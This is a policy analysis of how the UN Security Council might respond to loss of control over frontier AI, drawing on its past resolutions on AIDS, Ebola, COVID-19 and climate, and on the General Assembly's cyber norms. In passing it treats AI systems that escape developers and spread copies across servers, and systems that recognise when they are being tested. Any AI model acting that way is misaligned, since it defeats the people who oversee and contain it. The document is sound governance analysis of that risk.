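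The Council could more easily defend a narrower finding that the threat comes from running highly capable AI systems that their developers cannot reliably stop. This would exclude ordinary development, and governments could in principle check whether a system fit the description. They would first need to agree on a test of what "reliably" means, and the Scientific Panel has warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests. The United States could veto even this narrower finding, having told the Council in September that rapid advances in frontier AI were no reason to pause.

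## What the Council did about AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19, and what it refused to do about climate

Of the problems the Security Council has dealt with, diseases and climate change are the most similar to a loss of control over AI, because they can do enormous harm without anyone intending it. Between 2000 and 2021 the Council adopted resolutions on AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change, although it would not have ordered any state to do anything.

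### AIDS: training for peacekeepers

In January 2000, the Council discussed the impact of AIDS on peace in Africa. That July it adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, which stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security".

The practical part was almost entirely about peacekeepers. The Council asked the Secretary-General to improve their training on preventing HIV, and encouraged governments to offer them voluntary, confidential testing and treatment. It expressed only "keen interest" in more discussion among UN bodies, governments and industry about wider access to treatment.

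This was a small response to a disease that was killing more than a million people a year, but it dealt with peacekeeping, which the Council controls. An equivalent resolution on AI would cover the systems that UN missions use. Members could probably agree on one quite easily, but it would not affect frontier developers.

### Ebola: a threat to peace, but no orders

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa began in December 2013. Cases grew from 528 in mid-June 2014 to 5,335 in mid-September (Lupel and Snyder, 2017, *The Mission to Stop Ebola*). The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an international emergency on 8 August. Three weeks later the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asking for a coordinated international response.

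On 18 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which determined that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" was "a threat to international peace and security" (United Nations, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). The reasoning was fairly traditional. Liberia and Sierra Leone had come out of civil wars about a decade earlier, and members thought Ebola could reverse their recovery and cause more unrest.

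The American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the meeting that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, more than any before it. Scrip's *Ebola* gives the number as 134. The final list of co-sponsors, which the UN Security Council (2014) reissued the next day, includes China and Russia.

Despite the strong finding, the Council gave no orders. It encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis and isolation, called on other states to lift travel restrictions, and urged them to send medical staff and supplies. It also called on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. This direct appeal to companies is a useful precedent for AI. The Council could similarly call on a developer and the operators of its servers to preserve logs and shut down copies of a runaway system, though they would not have to comply.

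At the same meeting, Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the UN's first emergency health mission. The General Assembly, which controls the UN's budget, authorised it the next day. The mission closed on 31 July 2015. By early 2016 the outbreak had caused 28,638 cases and 11,316 deaths, according to the UN's review of the mission (United Nations, 2016).

### Did the attention help?

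There is better evidence that high-level UN attention helped raise money than that it helped save lives. In the UN's review, several agencies said the creation of UNMEER had made it easier to raise funds. Lupel and Snyder also count its effect on donors among its most important contributions. They report that by 1 December responders were isolating and treating over 70 per cent of patients in Liberia, Guinea and most of Sierra Leone, up from 28 per cent a month earlier. But local health workers, charities and foreign governments did much of this work, and Lupel and Snyder acknowledge that the mission's share is hard to separate from theirs. Their institute helped the UN carry out its review, so the two studies are not independent.

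It is even harder to credit the Council for the international response to Ebola. When it voted, President Obama had already announced that he would send 3,000 troops, and Ban praised that decision at the meeting. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* attributes the international mobilisation to the realisation that the epidemic could easily spread beyond Africa. That fear probably produced both the resolution and much of the aid. Still, *Between Securitisation and Neglect* describes the UN debate as galvanising, and notes that the US Congress agreed $5.4 billion in emergency funding by the end of the year.

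UNMEER had serious faults. Its headquarters were in Ghana, outside the affected countries, and at first it consulted too little with people already working in those countries. *The Ebola Outbreak* cites reviews that found coordination became harder while the mission was in the field. UNMEER could borrow vehicles and staff from UN peacekeeping, but the UN's staff lists lacked epidemiologists. This problem would be worse in an AI emergency, because the UN's trucks and aircraft would be of little use and many of the specialists would work for the companies involved.

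### COVID-19: a ceasefire that came too late

On 23 March 2020 Secretary-General Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that countries could fight COVID-19. On 2 April the General Assembly adopted a resolution on solidarity against the virus. The Security Council did not endorse the ceasefire until 1 July.

Crisis Group blames the delay mainly on bickering between the United States and China. China wanted the text to mention WHO, but the United States, which accused WHO of deferring to China, refused. What's In Blue's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) confirms the American objection. France and Tunisia, which had drafted the resolution, eventually got all fifteen votes for a version that left WHO out. That version, Resolution 2532, is in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020).

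In Resolution 2532 (2020), the Council considered that the COVID-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". This is milder than its 2014 finding on Ebola, when it used the verb "determining", which echoes Article 39, and found that a threat already existed. The 2020 wording belongs to Chapter VI, so ESIL Reflections' *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* reads the resolution as a recommendation.

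The Council used stronger language in the part of Resolution 2532 that called for action than it had in 2014. The resolution "demands" an immediate end to fighting in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda, whereas in 2014 the Council had only encouraged, called on and urged governments to provide staff and money and keep borders open. The language was probably stronger in 2020 because the Council was telling combatants to stop fighting, which is much closer to its usual work.

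The demand achieved little. The Council also called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, but exempted military operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida and other groups it had designated as terrorists. By July the governments and armed groups that had welcomed Guterres's appeal had lost interest in it. Crisis Group calls the resolution "a dead letter". Pobjie considers it legally significant but agrees that the delay "vastly diminished" its practical and symbolic impact.

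The Council moved much faster in 2021, after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as US president. The United Kingdom circulated a draft resolution on vaccines on 18 February, and the Council adopted it unanimously as Resolution 2565 eight days later. *UN urges warring parties to halt fighting for vaccinations* (Lederer, 2021) reports that 112 countries co-sponsored it. This time the text praised WHO's "crucial role". The speed suggests that the delay in 2020 was due more to the quarrel between Washington and Beijing than to any doubt that the Council should deal with a pandemic.

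In Resolution 2565, the Council demanded that parties to armed conflicts pause their fighting so that health workers could vaccinate people against COVID-19, but it only invited developed economies to donate doses. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on obstacles to vaccination and said it intended to review specific cases he raised. The Council had taken a similar approach to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, when it sought safe access for health workers in areas where armed groups were active, according to *Public Health Round-up*. In both cases the Council was firmest about the conduct of parties to a war, which an AI company that has lost control of a system is not.

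### The climate draft

Ireland and Niger wrote the draft climate resolution (UN Security Council, 2021), which acknowledged that the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement were the primary forums for negotiating the world's response to climate change. The draft mainly asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on how climate change affected conflicts already on the Council's agenda, and to make climate-related risks "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. It did not use Chapter VII or find that climate change was a threat to the peace.

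On 13 December 2021, twelve Council members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021). Russia's vote was a veto. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, one more than the vaccine resolution that the Council had adopted unanimously ten months earlier.

| Text | How it describes the danger | What it mainly sought | Result |
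|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1308, AIDS (2000) | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | HIV training, testing and treatment for peacekeepers | Adopted |
| Resolution 2177, Ebola (2014) | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Medical aid and an end to travel restrictions | Adopted |
| Resolution 2532, COVID-19 (2020) | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | A ceasefire | Adopted |
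| Climate draft (2021) | "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability" | Reports, analysis and training | Vetoed |

Russia objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the draft would distract the Council from the real causes of wars. He also called it a time bomb, because climate change affects the whole world and members could therefore put almost any country on the agenda. India said the draft would move decisions from a consensus process involving all states to a body that included some of the main historical emitters. China thought it "far from clear" how climate change leads to security risks, and feared that developed countries would gain new excuses for breaking their climate promises.

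Some of the opposition to the climate draft was about what might follow it. The draft did not use Chapter VII, but two weeks before the vote a Russian diplomat warned that using it for climate "might be very dangerous", according to What's In Blue's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). The United States raised a similar objection to dialogue on AI in September 2026. A mild text may not reassure a government that is worried about the next one.

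Niger's ambassador asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 if another body's responsibility for an issue was a reason to stay out of it. Only the Council could plausibly demand a ceasefire in every conflict on its agenda, which may justify the COVID-19 resolutions, but the climate draft also dealt largely with the Council's own work, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention. The difference was therefore probably more political than legal. Climate change raised the question of who was responsible and who should pay, and the draft had no end date.

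Kenya voted for the draft but declined to co-sponsor it, and told the Council it should have the "moral courage to also deal with the major emitters". A resolution on AI that covered only misuse by terrorists could draw the same complaint.

The Council continued to work on climate after the veto. Members still met in their informal expert group, and they had already mentioned climate change in texts on places such as Somalia, Mali and the Lake Chad Basin. China said it preferred this approach. National positions can change. The United States helped stop an earlier German draft in 2020, but it voted for the 2021 draft.

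### How far AI resembles these cases

By the time the Council met on Ebola, more than 5,500 people had caught the disease and far more than 2,500 had died, according to WHO's director-general, who told members that these figures were vast underestimates. A health worker in Liberia told the Council by video that his clinic was turning patients away and that they were dying at its front door. No loss of control over AI has caused anything comparable. The hypothetical hospital emergency might, but investigators would still have to separate deaths caused by missing records from deaths that would have happened anyway. Governments that found the evidence on climate too weak could make the same objection about AI with more reason.

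WHO gave the Council case counts, safety protocols and a plan with twelve critical actions. In Resolution 2177, members urged governments to follow existing recommendations. AI has no equivalent of WHO, and there is no agreed list of steps for stopping a system that has escaped its developer. Without an agency, members would avoid an argument like the one over naming WHO, but opponents could still say that AI belongs outside the Council, as Russia already does.

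The presidents' letter about Ebola made it much harder to object that the UN was interfering in the affected countries. The four countries in the hypothetical AI emergency could write a similar letter, but the state that hosts the developer might not. Even the governments affected by Ebola gave WHO falsely low case numbers for months because they did not want travel and trade restrictions, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. An AI developer's host state would have a similar motive.

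The Council would need to respond differently to those restrictions in an AI incident. It wanted countries to keep their links with West Africa open, partly so that help could arrive. To contain a spreading AI system, engineers might need to cut network connections and shut down servers, and other countries might block traffic from the host state. Some of this would be necessary, but governments that expect severe isolation after reporting an incident will be tempted to report late.

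The biggest difference between these epidemics and frontier AI is where the danger comes from. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries", and no government had an industry to protect from the resolution. The dispute over COVID-19 shows that cooperation can weaken quickly when permanent members blame each other, even when they all want the danger to end. Frontier AI is more like climate change, because it comes from valuable industries in powerful countries. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States, a major emitter, voted for the climate draft while Russia vetoed it. But emissions come from almost everywhere, whereas the leading AI developers are few and mostly American or Chinese. A resolution on a runaway system could therefore affect a particular company in a permanent member state, and that state would have a strong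 reason to resist and could veto the resolution.

The Council would also have less time to act in an AI emergency. It acted on Ebola nine months after the outbreak began, when cases were doubling every three weeks. That was terribly late, but the epidemic was slow enough for more beds and burial teams to make a difference. Twenty days passed between the presidents' letter and Resolution 2177, and even the quick vaccine resolution took eight days from the first draft, while the attack on Hugging Face was over in five days. Council members could save some time by preparing in advance a short text that asks the developer's host state for information, calls on companies to help contain the system, and asks the Secretary-General to coordinate assistance. They would then have to argue only about the facts and the names.

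## What the Council could order, and whether the permanent members would allow it

Once the Security Council has found a threat to the peace, it can respond under the UN Charter with measures ranging from recommendations to military force. A few of these would suit an AI emergency, and the Council could also impose general rules on frontier AI. But most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and either country could veto any of these actions.

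### From advice to force

The Council's mildest option is a recommendation. In the hypothetical hospital emergency, it could recommend that the host state make the company share its logs. The state could refuse, but a government that wanted to cooperate could more easily defend handing secrets to foreigners if the UN had asked for them.

Article 40 of the UN Charter's *Chapter VII* lets the Council "call upon the parties concerned" to take provisional measures that keep a situation from getting worse. These measures do not affect anyone's rights or claims, so the host state could order the company to suspend its system and preserve its records without admitting fault. The Council could also call on the four affected governments not to retaliate.

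Lawyers disagree about whether a call under Article 40 is binding, but the Council can settle the question by stating in the resolution that it is. In Resolution 1696 of July 2006, the Council cited Article 40 to make Iran's suspension of uranium enrichment mandatory. Iran ignored the order, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An order to suspend an AI system could follow the same pattern, but nearly five months between the order and the sanctions would be far too long if the system was still spreading.

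Article 41 covers sanctions and other measures short of force, including the interruption of economic relations and of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that this wording gives some support for measures against digital networks, and the list is not exhaustive. The Council could therefore require states to make server operators disconnect every copy of a runaway system. Article 41 is probably the Charter power best suited to a loss of control, because it does not require a culprit. Such an order would need careful drafting, since hospitals depend on some of the same networks.

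If a government refused to restrain a dangerous project, the Council could ban the sale of AI chips to that country or freeze the developer's assets abroad. Article 48 lets the Council require all UN members, or only some of them, to carry out a measure, so a chip ban could apply only to the few states whose companies make the chips or chipmaking equipment. Such a ban would leave a gap because Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, is not a UN member.

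The Council normally reaches companies through states. Its sanctions lists name firms and individuals, and governments then make banks and shippers enforce the lists. The logistics company DHL, for example, screens its shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European lists, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Cloud providers could similarly check who rents large amounts of computing power, but only if national law required it or they chose to.

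Article 42 lets the Council take action by air, sea or land forces when it thinks milder measures are inadequate. The Charter's drafters expected states to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no state has signed one, so the Council instead authorises willing governments to act. Those governments could bomb a data centre, but this would achieve little if copies of the AI system were running in several countries, and it might destroy evidence of how the system had escaped.

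Security Council Report also describes an argument that Article 42 could cover forcible cyber operations. The Council might then permit a state to break into foreign servers and disable the copies. This would be less destructive than bombing, but it would let one government's hackers into other countries' networks, and it would make sense to ask those countries for consent first. A permanent member could veto either kind of force against itself.

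### Council legislation: Resolutions 1373 and 1540

These measures usually respond to a particular crisis. Council legislation instead imposes general duties on every state. The two main examples concern terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

In *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, the Council required states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets "without delay", deny them safe haven and share early warnings with other states. It also set up a committee of all fifteen Council members and called on states to report within 90 days. *Taking stock* (Musmeci, 2023) describes most of the resolution's operative paragraphs as general measures that the Council imposed unilaterally on all states. The resolution reaches private parties through governments, each of which must prohibit "any persons and entities within their territories" from funding terrorists.

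*Resolution 1540 (2004)* is a closer model for AI because it deals with dangerous technology. It forbids states from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to adopt and enforce laws against such efforts, and to secure the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports. The Council asked states for first reports within six months and gave a new committee up to two years to examine them. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the resolution did not authorise force, so its effectiveness would depend largely on the committee and supporting states.

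Nearly all UN members have reported on Resolution 1540 at least once, but they seldom follow up. By August 2025, 185 of the 193 members had sent a first report, according to a UN text of a statement by the 1540 committee's chair. The committee had received 539 reports in 21 years, an average of fewer than three per reporting state, and only two states had added information during the latest reporting period. By 2026, 157 states had named a contact point.

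Reports show what governments say they have done, but there is less evidence of what they enforce. Twenty-two years after the Council required effective export controls everywhere, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states, have enacted export-control laws, according to UNODA's newsletter. Council members have pointed to uneven capacity and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries. Nobody can say with much confidence how many weapons plots the resolution has prevented.

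The committee has trouble working. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), it had no chair in March 2026, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The committee approves the experts' proposals under a no-objection procedure, so any one member can block them. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants less oversight of their work and has complained that one member's opposition kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee's comprehensive review of how states are carrying out the resolution is due by December 2027.

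Resolution 1373 has a stronger inspection system, because UN experts visit countries to assess their counter-terrorism measures, though only with the government's consent. A serious flaw is that the resolution never defines terrorism, which left governments free to use the measures it required against political opponents. A resolution on AI would need to define more tightly what it covers.

### A model resolution on frontier AI

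A resolution on frontier AI could copy the structure of Resolution 1540. After finding that the operation of highly capable systems that developers cannot reliably stop is a threat to the peace, the Council would impose five duties on every state:

| Duty | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| License the training and operation of frontier AI, and prohibit both without a licence | The national laws required by Resolution 1540; Bengio's proposal to the Council | Compare national lists of licences with chip sales and data-centre power use |
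| Make developers isolate dangerous tests and keep a working way to stop every copy | Resolution 1540's rules on securing materials; the failed isolation in the 2026 incidents | National inspectors run tests, with invited foreign experts |
| Report serious incidents to the committee and affected states within 24 hours | Resolution 1373's early-warning duty; requests from all four briefers in September 2026 | Compare the reports with accounts from victims and independent investigators |
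| Protect models from theft and control exports of advanced chips | Resolution 1540's physical protection and export controls | Security audits and customs records |
| On request, make server operators preserve logs and shut down runaway copies | Resolution 1373's duty to help other states obtain evidence | Practice exercises, then a review after each real emergency |

The 24-hour limit is short because the attack on Hugging Face lasted only five days. A first report could cover only what had happened, which systems were involved and whether they were still running. The company could give its government the technical details later.

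Frontier AI would be harder to define. The Council could set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which governments can estimate fairly easily. But a fixed number would go out of date as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the committee would need authority to revise it.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so its criminal-law duties don't cover the permanent members' own arsenals. Those members would probably want a similar exemption for military AI. If the drafters of an AI resolution copied the definition unchanged, a company with a defence contract, or perhaps even an ordinary licence, could claim that it was acting under state authority. The drafters could limit the exemption to systems that armed forces run themselves, but the resolution would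 still not cover some of the most dangerous systems.

Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws and controls, a phrase it uses five times without defining how strict they must be. For weapons materials, governments could at least look to existing treaties and specialised bodies such as the IAEA. AI has no equivalent agency, so each host state would largely decide for itself whether its licensing and containment rules were good enough.

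A large number of reports would not fix this. Most states have no frontier developer and could truthfully send a page or two. The reports that mattered would come from a handful of governments. The United States and China would both sit on the committee, and under the current no-objection procedure either could block an awkward question from the experts.

The committee would therefore have a better chance of enforcing notification than containment. A hospital or a foreign government may notice an attack that the host state has failed to report, as Hugging Face did when it published its record of the break-in. Outsiders are much less likely to find out about a badly isolated test that happened to end safely.

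### How the votes could fall

The model resolution would need nine votes and no veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971 that a permanent member can abstain without blocking a text. The voting could go in several ways:

| Hypothetical vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone opposes it | 14 | 1 | 0 | Defeated by veto |
| The United States and China both oppose it | 13 | 2 | 0 | Defeated by veto |
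| The United States and China both abstain | 13 | 0 | 2 | Adopted |
| The same two and five elected members abstain | 8 | 0 | 7 | Defeated, one vote short |

Of these results, a 14 to 1 defeat is the most likely for the full model resolution. The United States has told the Council that it opposes new global controls on frontier AI, which would include licensing. China might also cast a veto over inspections or chip exports, although it generally supports UN governance. Reuters described the two countries as the dominant players in AI development and said they remained divided over whether the technology needs global guardrails.

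If both abstained, the resolution would still bind them, because Article 25 makes no exception for members that abstain. But they would be unlikely to abstain unless the text already suited them.

A vote on Sudan shows the kind of concession that an abstention can require. In March 2005 the Council referred the violence in Darfur to the International Criminal Court by eleven votes to none, with the United States and China among the four members that abstained. The United States disliked the Court, but the resolution exempted its personnel, and those of every other country outside the Court's treaty except Sudan, when they took part in operations authorised by the Council or the African Union.

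Similar bargaining over AI could produce a resolution that bound everyone in name but required very little of American and Chinese laboratories. The sponsors would have to decide which duties they could give up. Dropping licensing would make an American abstention more plausible, and the remaining duties on notification and emergency help would still be useful. If those were dropped too, the resolution would hardly be worth negotiating.

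### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on

The best evidence of what China and the United States might both accept comes from their own talks. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted an analyst who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable.

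The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text called it an AI dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More important, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

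The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping said that AI must remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together.

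The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). He seems to have had no objection to safety measures as long as the United States negotiated them directly with China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if both countries honour this agreement, it does not cover a commercial laboratory that cannot stop its own system.

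Notification has the most support in these talks of the model resolution's five duties, because both governments have accepted that some incidents are worth telling a rival about, but they have not agreed to tell anyone else. Neither country would have much reason to veto a Council resolution that welcomed their channel and encouraged other states to set up similar ones. Turning that encouragement into a duty to inform every affected state would be considerably harder.

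Chip controls would be the hardest duty to agree on. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute after the November meeting. China would have good reason to suspect that a global duty was meant to give American restrictions the force of international law. Any sponsor who wanted China to abstain would probably have to leave chip controls out of the resolution.

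### What remains after a veto

Under General Assembly resolution 76/262, adopted without a vote in April 2022, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already discussing the same situation in an emergency special session. The member that cast the veto gets an early place on the speakers' list but does not have to use it, and the Assembly does not have to decide anything.

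After a 14 to 1 vote on frontier AI, the debate would let governments outside the Council ask the United States which duties it objected to and what it proposed to do about dangerous systems. This could embarrass Washington, which co-sponsored resolution 76/262. It could also help the sponsors find out whether a narrower text could pass. In an emergency, ten working days could be far too long to wait.

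Uniting for Peace is quicker and goes further. This 1950 Assembly resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency special session of the Assembly, which can meet within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call the session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

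In February 2022, eleven Council members called such a session on Ukraine over Russia's opposition. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its forces. The Assembly could not order a withdrawal, and Russia kept fighting, but the votes showed how isolated Russia was and gave other governments a common position.

In an AI emergency, the Assembly could recommend, by a two-thirds majority, that states disconnect copies of the system or stop supplying the developer with chips. This could work reasonably well if the countries hosting the servers wanted to cooperate, since their governments could act under their own laws. It would do much less about servers in a country that refused. Uniting for Peace mentions recommending force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a runaway system would more likely be a threat to the peace.

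The Assembly could also create a body to collect evidence. It did this for Syria in December 2016, after repeated vetoes in the Council, and investigators gathered evidence of serious crimes even though Bashar al-Assad's government never let them into the country. A similar body for AI could collect logs from victims and willing server operators. It would still struggle to find out what had happened inside the company, where most of the evidence about a loss of control would be.

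### Should fifteen states make law for everyone?

Even if the United States and China agreed to the model resolution, other governments could object that treaties normally bind only the states that accept them. Fifteen governments would be writing rules for 193, and the five with vetoes could protect themselves from any rule they disliked. IILJ's *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006), a panel report from an institute at New York University, describes the tension between responding to threats effectively and doing so legitimately. It also notes that states can refuse to comply if the Council stretches its powers too far.

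Critics had good reason to complain about the process that produced Resolution 1540. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* that an American draft circulated among the permanent members for months before the elected members or the public could discuss it. The Acronym Institute, another disarmament group, found that states worried that the Council was acting as a legislature and that the text might legitimise some countries' weapons while saying little about disarmament. The final version met many of their concerns, but some distrust remained, which the institute suggested might have reflected dissatisfaction with the process more than the result.

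A resolution on AI would draw a similar complaint. The countries already ahead could decide which systems were too dangerous, then use licensing and export controls to keep others from catching up. Developing countries would have particular reason to worry about losing access to chips, since many already complain in the Council about unequal access to AI.

The usual reply is that treaties can take too long. In September 2003, President George W. Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540, and seven months later it bound every state. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. UN members also accepted in the Charter that the Council would act on their behalf. A duty to license frontier AI developers would be very little burden for most members because they have no such developers.

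This reply is convincing for incident notification and emergency help, where delay could be dangerous and the duties would not stop a country from developing AI. It is weaker for export controls and licensing, which would shape for years who could build advanced AI. The Council could ask the Assembly to negotiate those rules. In the meantime, the Council could impose only temporary ones, holding open debates on the draft before it votes.

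Any expiry date would have to apply to the duties themselves. The Council gave the 1540 committee no more than two years in 2004, but it put no time limit on the duties and was still renewing the committee's mandate in 2022.

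## How rules on cyber operations came from the General Assembly instead

Governments that object to fifteen states writing rules for everyone usually prefer to negotiate in the General Assembly. They have already done this for cyber operations. As with frontier AI, companies own much of the technology, evidence is hard to get, and harm can cross borders very quickly. States took 17 years to produce voluntary norms and another ten to agree on a permanent forum. They are now handling military AI in much the same way.

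### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998 with a resolution on information technology and international security. The Assembly adopted it, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and has kept the subject on its agenda since, as Security Council Report recounts. Governments also debate the subject in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, where every member state has a seat.

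Small groups of government experts did the detailed work. The first had 15 members from different regions and met in 2004 and 2005. Five more had met by 2021. Their reports needed consensus, and the fifth of the six groups failed to reach it in 2017.

The United States and Russia then introduced rival resolutions in 2018, and the Assembly adopted both. The American resolution created a sixth expert group of 25 members, including one from each permanent member of the Council. The Russian resolution created an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join. The two groups had broadly similar mandates and duplicated a lot of work while they ran side by side until 2021. Only the open format continued afterwards. A second working group, which Singapore chaired, finished in July 2025 by recommending a permanent body, now called the Global Mechanism. The Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution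 80/16, according to UNODA.

The Global Mechanism held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the Mechanism will work in five-year cycles, with annual sessions for four years and a review conference in the fifth. The review will consider how the Mechanism works but not whether it continues, so governments no longer have to negotiate what comes next. They have also lost the closing deadlines that used to push them to compromise.

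The Mechanism works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Governments have already argued over who should appoint the people running its two thematic groups, one on specific threats and the other on helping states build their skills. These groups are due to meet for the first time on 7 December. They are supposed to draw on outside expertise, but governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Any one government could block an applicant without giving a reason.

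### What states agreed on

States have repeatedly affirmed by consensus that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what they do in cyberspace. The Charter's rules include the ban on the use of force and the duty to settle disputes peacefully. These affirmations make it much harder for a government to argue that an attack is lawful just because it used computers.

In 2015 an expert group set out eleven norms of responsible behaviour, which the Assembly later endorsed. Among other things, states should protect their own critical infrastructure and should not violate international law by intentionally damaging another country's. They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving digital technology. They should respond to requests for help from states whose critical infrastructure is hit by malicious activity. The norms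 are not legally binding, although an act that ignores one may also violate a treaty or another legal duty.

The most practical result is the contact directory for digital incidents, which states agreed in 2022 to create and opened in 2024. By January 2026, 121 states, nearly two-thirds of the UN's members, had named a contact. EU Cyber Direct still lists turning the directory into a working tool for crisis communication among the Mechanism's likely early tasks, so a call in an emergency may not get a useful answer.

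### Whether governments behaved differently

There is little evidence that the norms have made states attack one another less. The NotPetya attack on Ukraine came two years after the experts wrote the norms, and the complaints from Georgia and Albania followed. In September 2025 Moldova accused Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation during its parliamentary elections. Russia has complained of more than 12 million cyberattacks on its election commission's website and accused mainly the United States of orchestrating them. Security Council Report's *February 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) described cyber threats as increasingly frequent, sophisticated and destructive.

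These letters are also weak evidence, because they contain allegations that the accused governments often deny. A rise in complaints could even mean that the norms matter, since a government has more reason to complain when it can point to a standard its rival accepted. Nobody can count the operations that governments considered and then dropped. Still, if the norms had made a large difference, there should be some sign of it by now in the most serious attacks.

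The General Assembly's rules may have had more effect on how governments handle incidents. None of the letters that Security Council Report gives as examples describes a cyber operation as a "use of force" or an "armed attack", terms that could help a government justify retaliation. Two decades of talks may have contributed to this restraint, or governments may just not want a war. In 2024, Russia advised Lebanon to use the contact directory, which is another small sign that the Assembly's work matters during a crisis.

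The norms do not provide for inspectors or penalties. EU Cyber Direct hopes that the Mechanism's regular sessions will at least make governments show what they have done to implement the norms since the previous session.

### Why the Council stayed in the background

The Council held its first formal meeting on cyber threats on 29 June 2021, 23 years after Russia's resolution in the Assembly. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told that meeting that the debate belonged with all UN members rather than a "tight circle of technologically developed states", according to The Moscow Times' *US, Russia at Odds as UN Council Confronts Threat of Cyberattacks* (2021). In 2024 he said that attacks are extremely hard to trace, and that until this changes, Council discussions could become an exchange of "unsubstantiated allegations".

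This argument suits a government that often faces such allegations, but the Council's discussion of Georgia in 2020 showed that the argument is partly right. Russia also loses very little by moving the subject to the Assembly. It can block a decision in the Global Mechanism just as it can in the Council, and it can present itself as a defender of countries without a Council seat.

China has taken a similar position. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and said other platforms were more appropriate for it. China could easily raise the same objection if an AI system were locking hospital records.

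Many smaller states had their own reasons to prefer the Assembly, where they have a seat. Egypt told the Council in June 2024 that it should not act as "a legislative body" on matters that need an inclusive process. Brazil worried that another forum would use up scarce resources and make agreement harder, though it accepted that the Council could respond to specific incidents with tangible effects on peace. Even the strongest supporters of a Council role mostly left rule-making to the Assembly. In a joint statement that June, 63 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, said the Council's work on cybersecurity must reinforce and complement the Assembly's.

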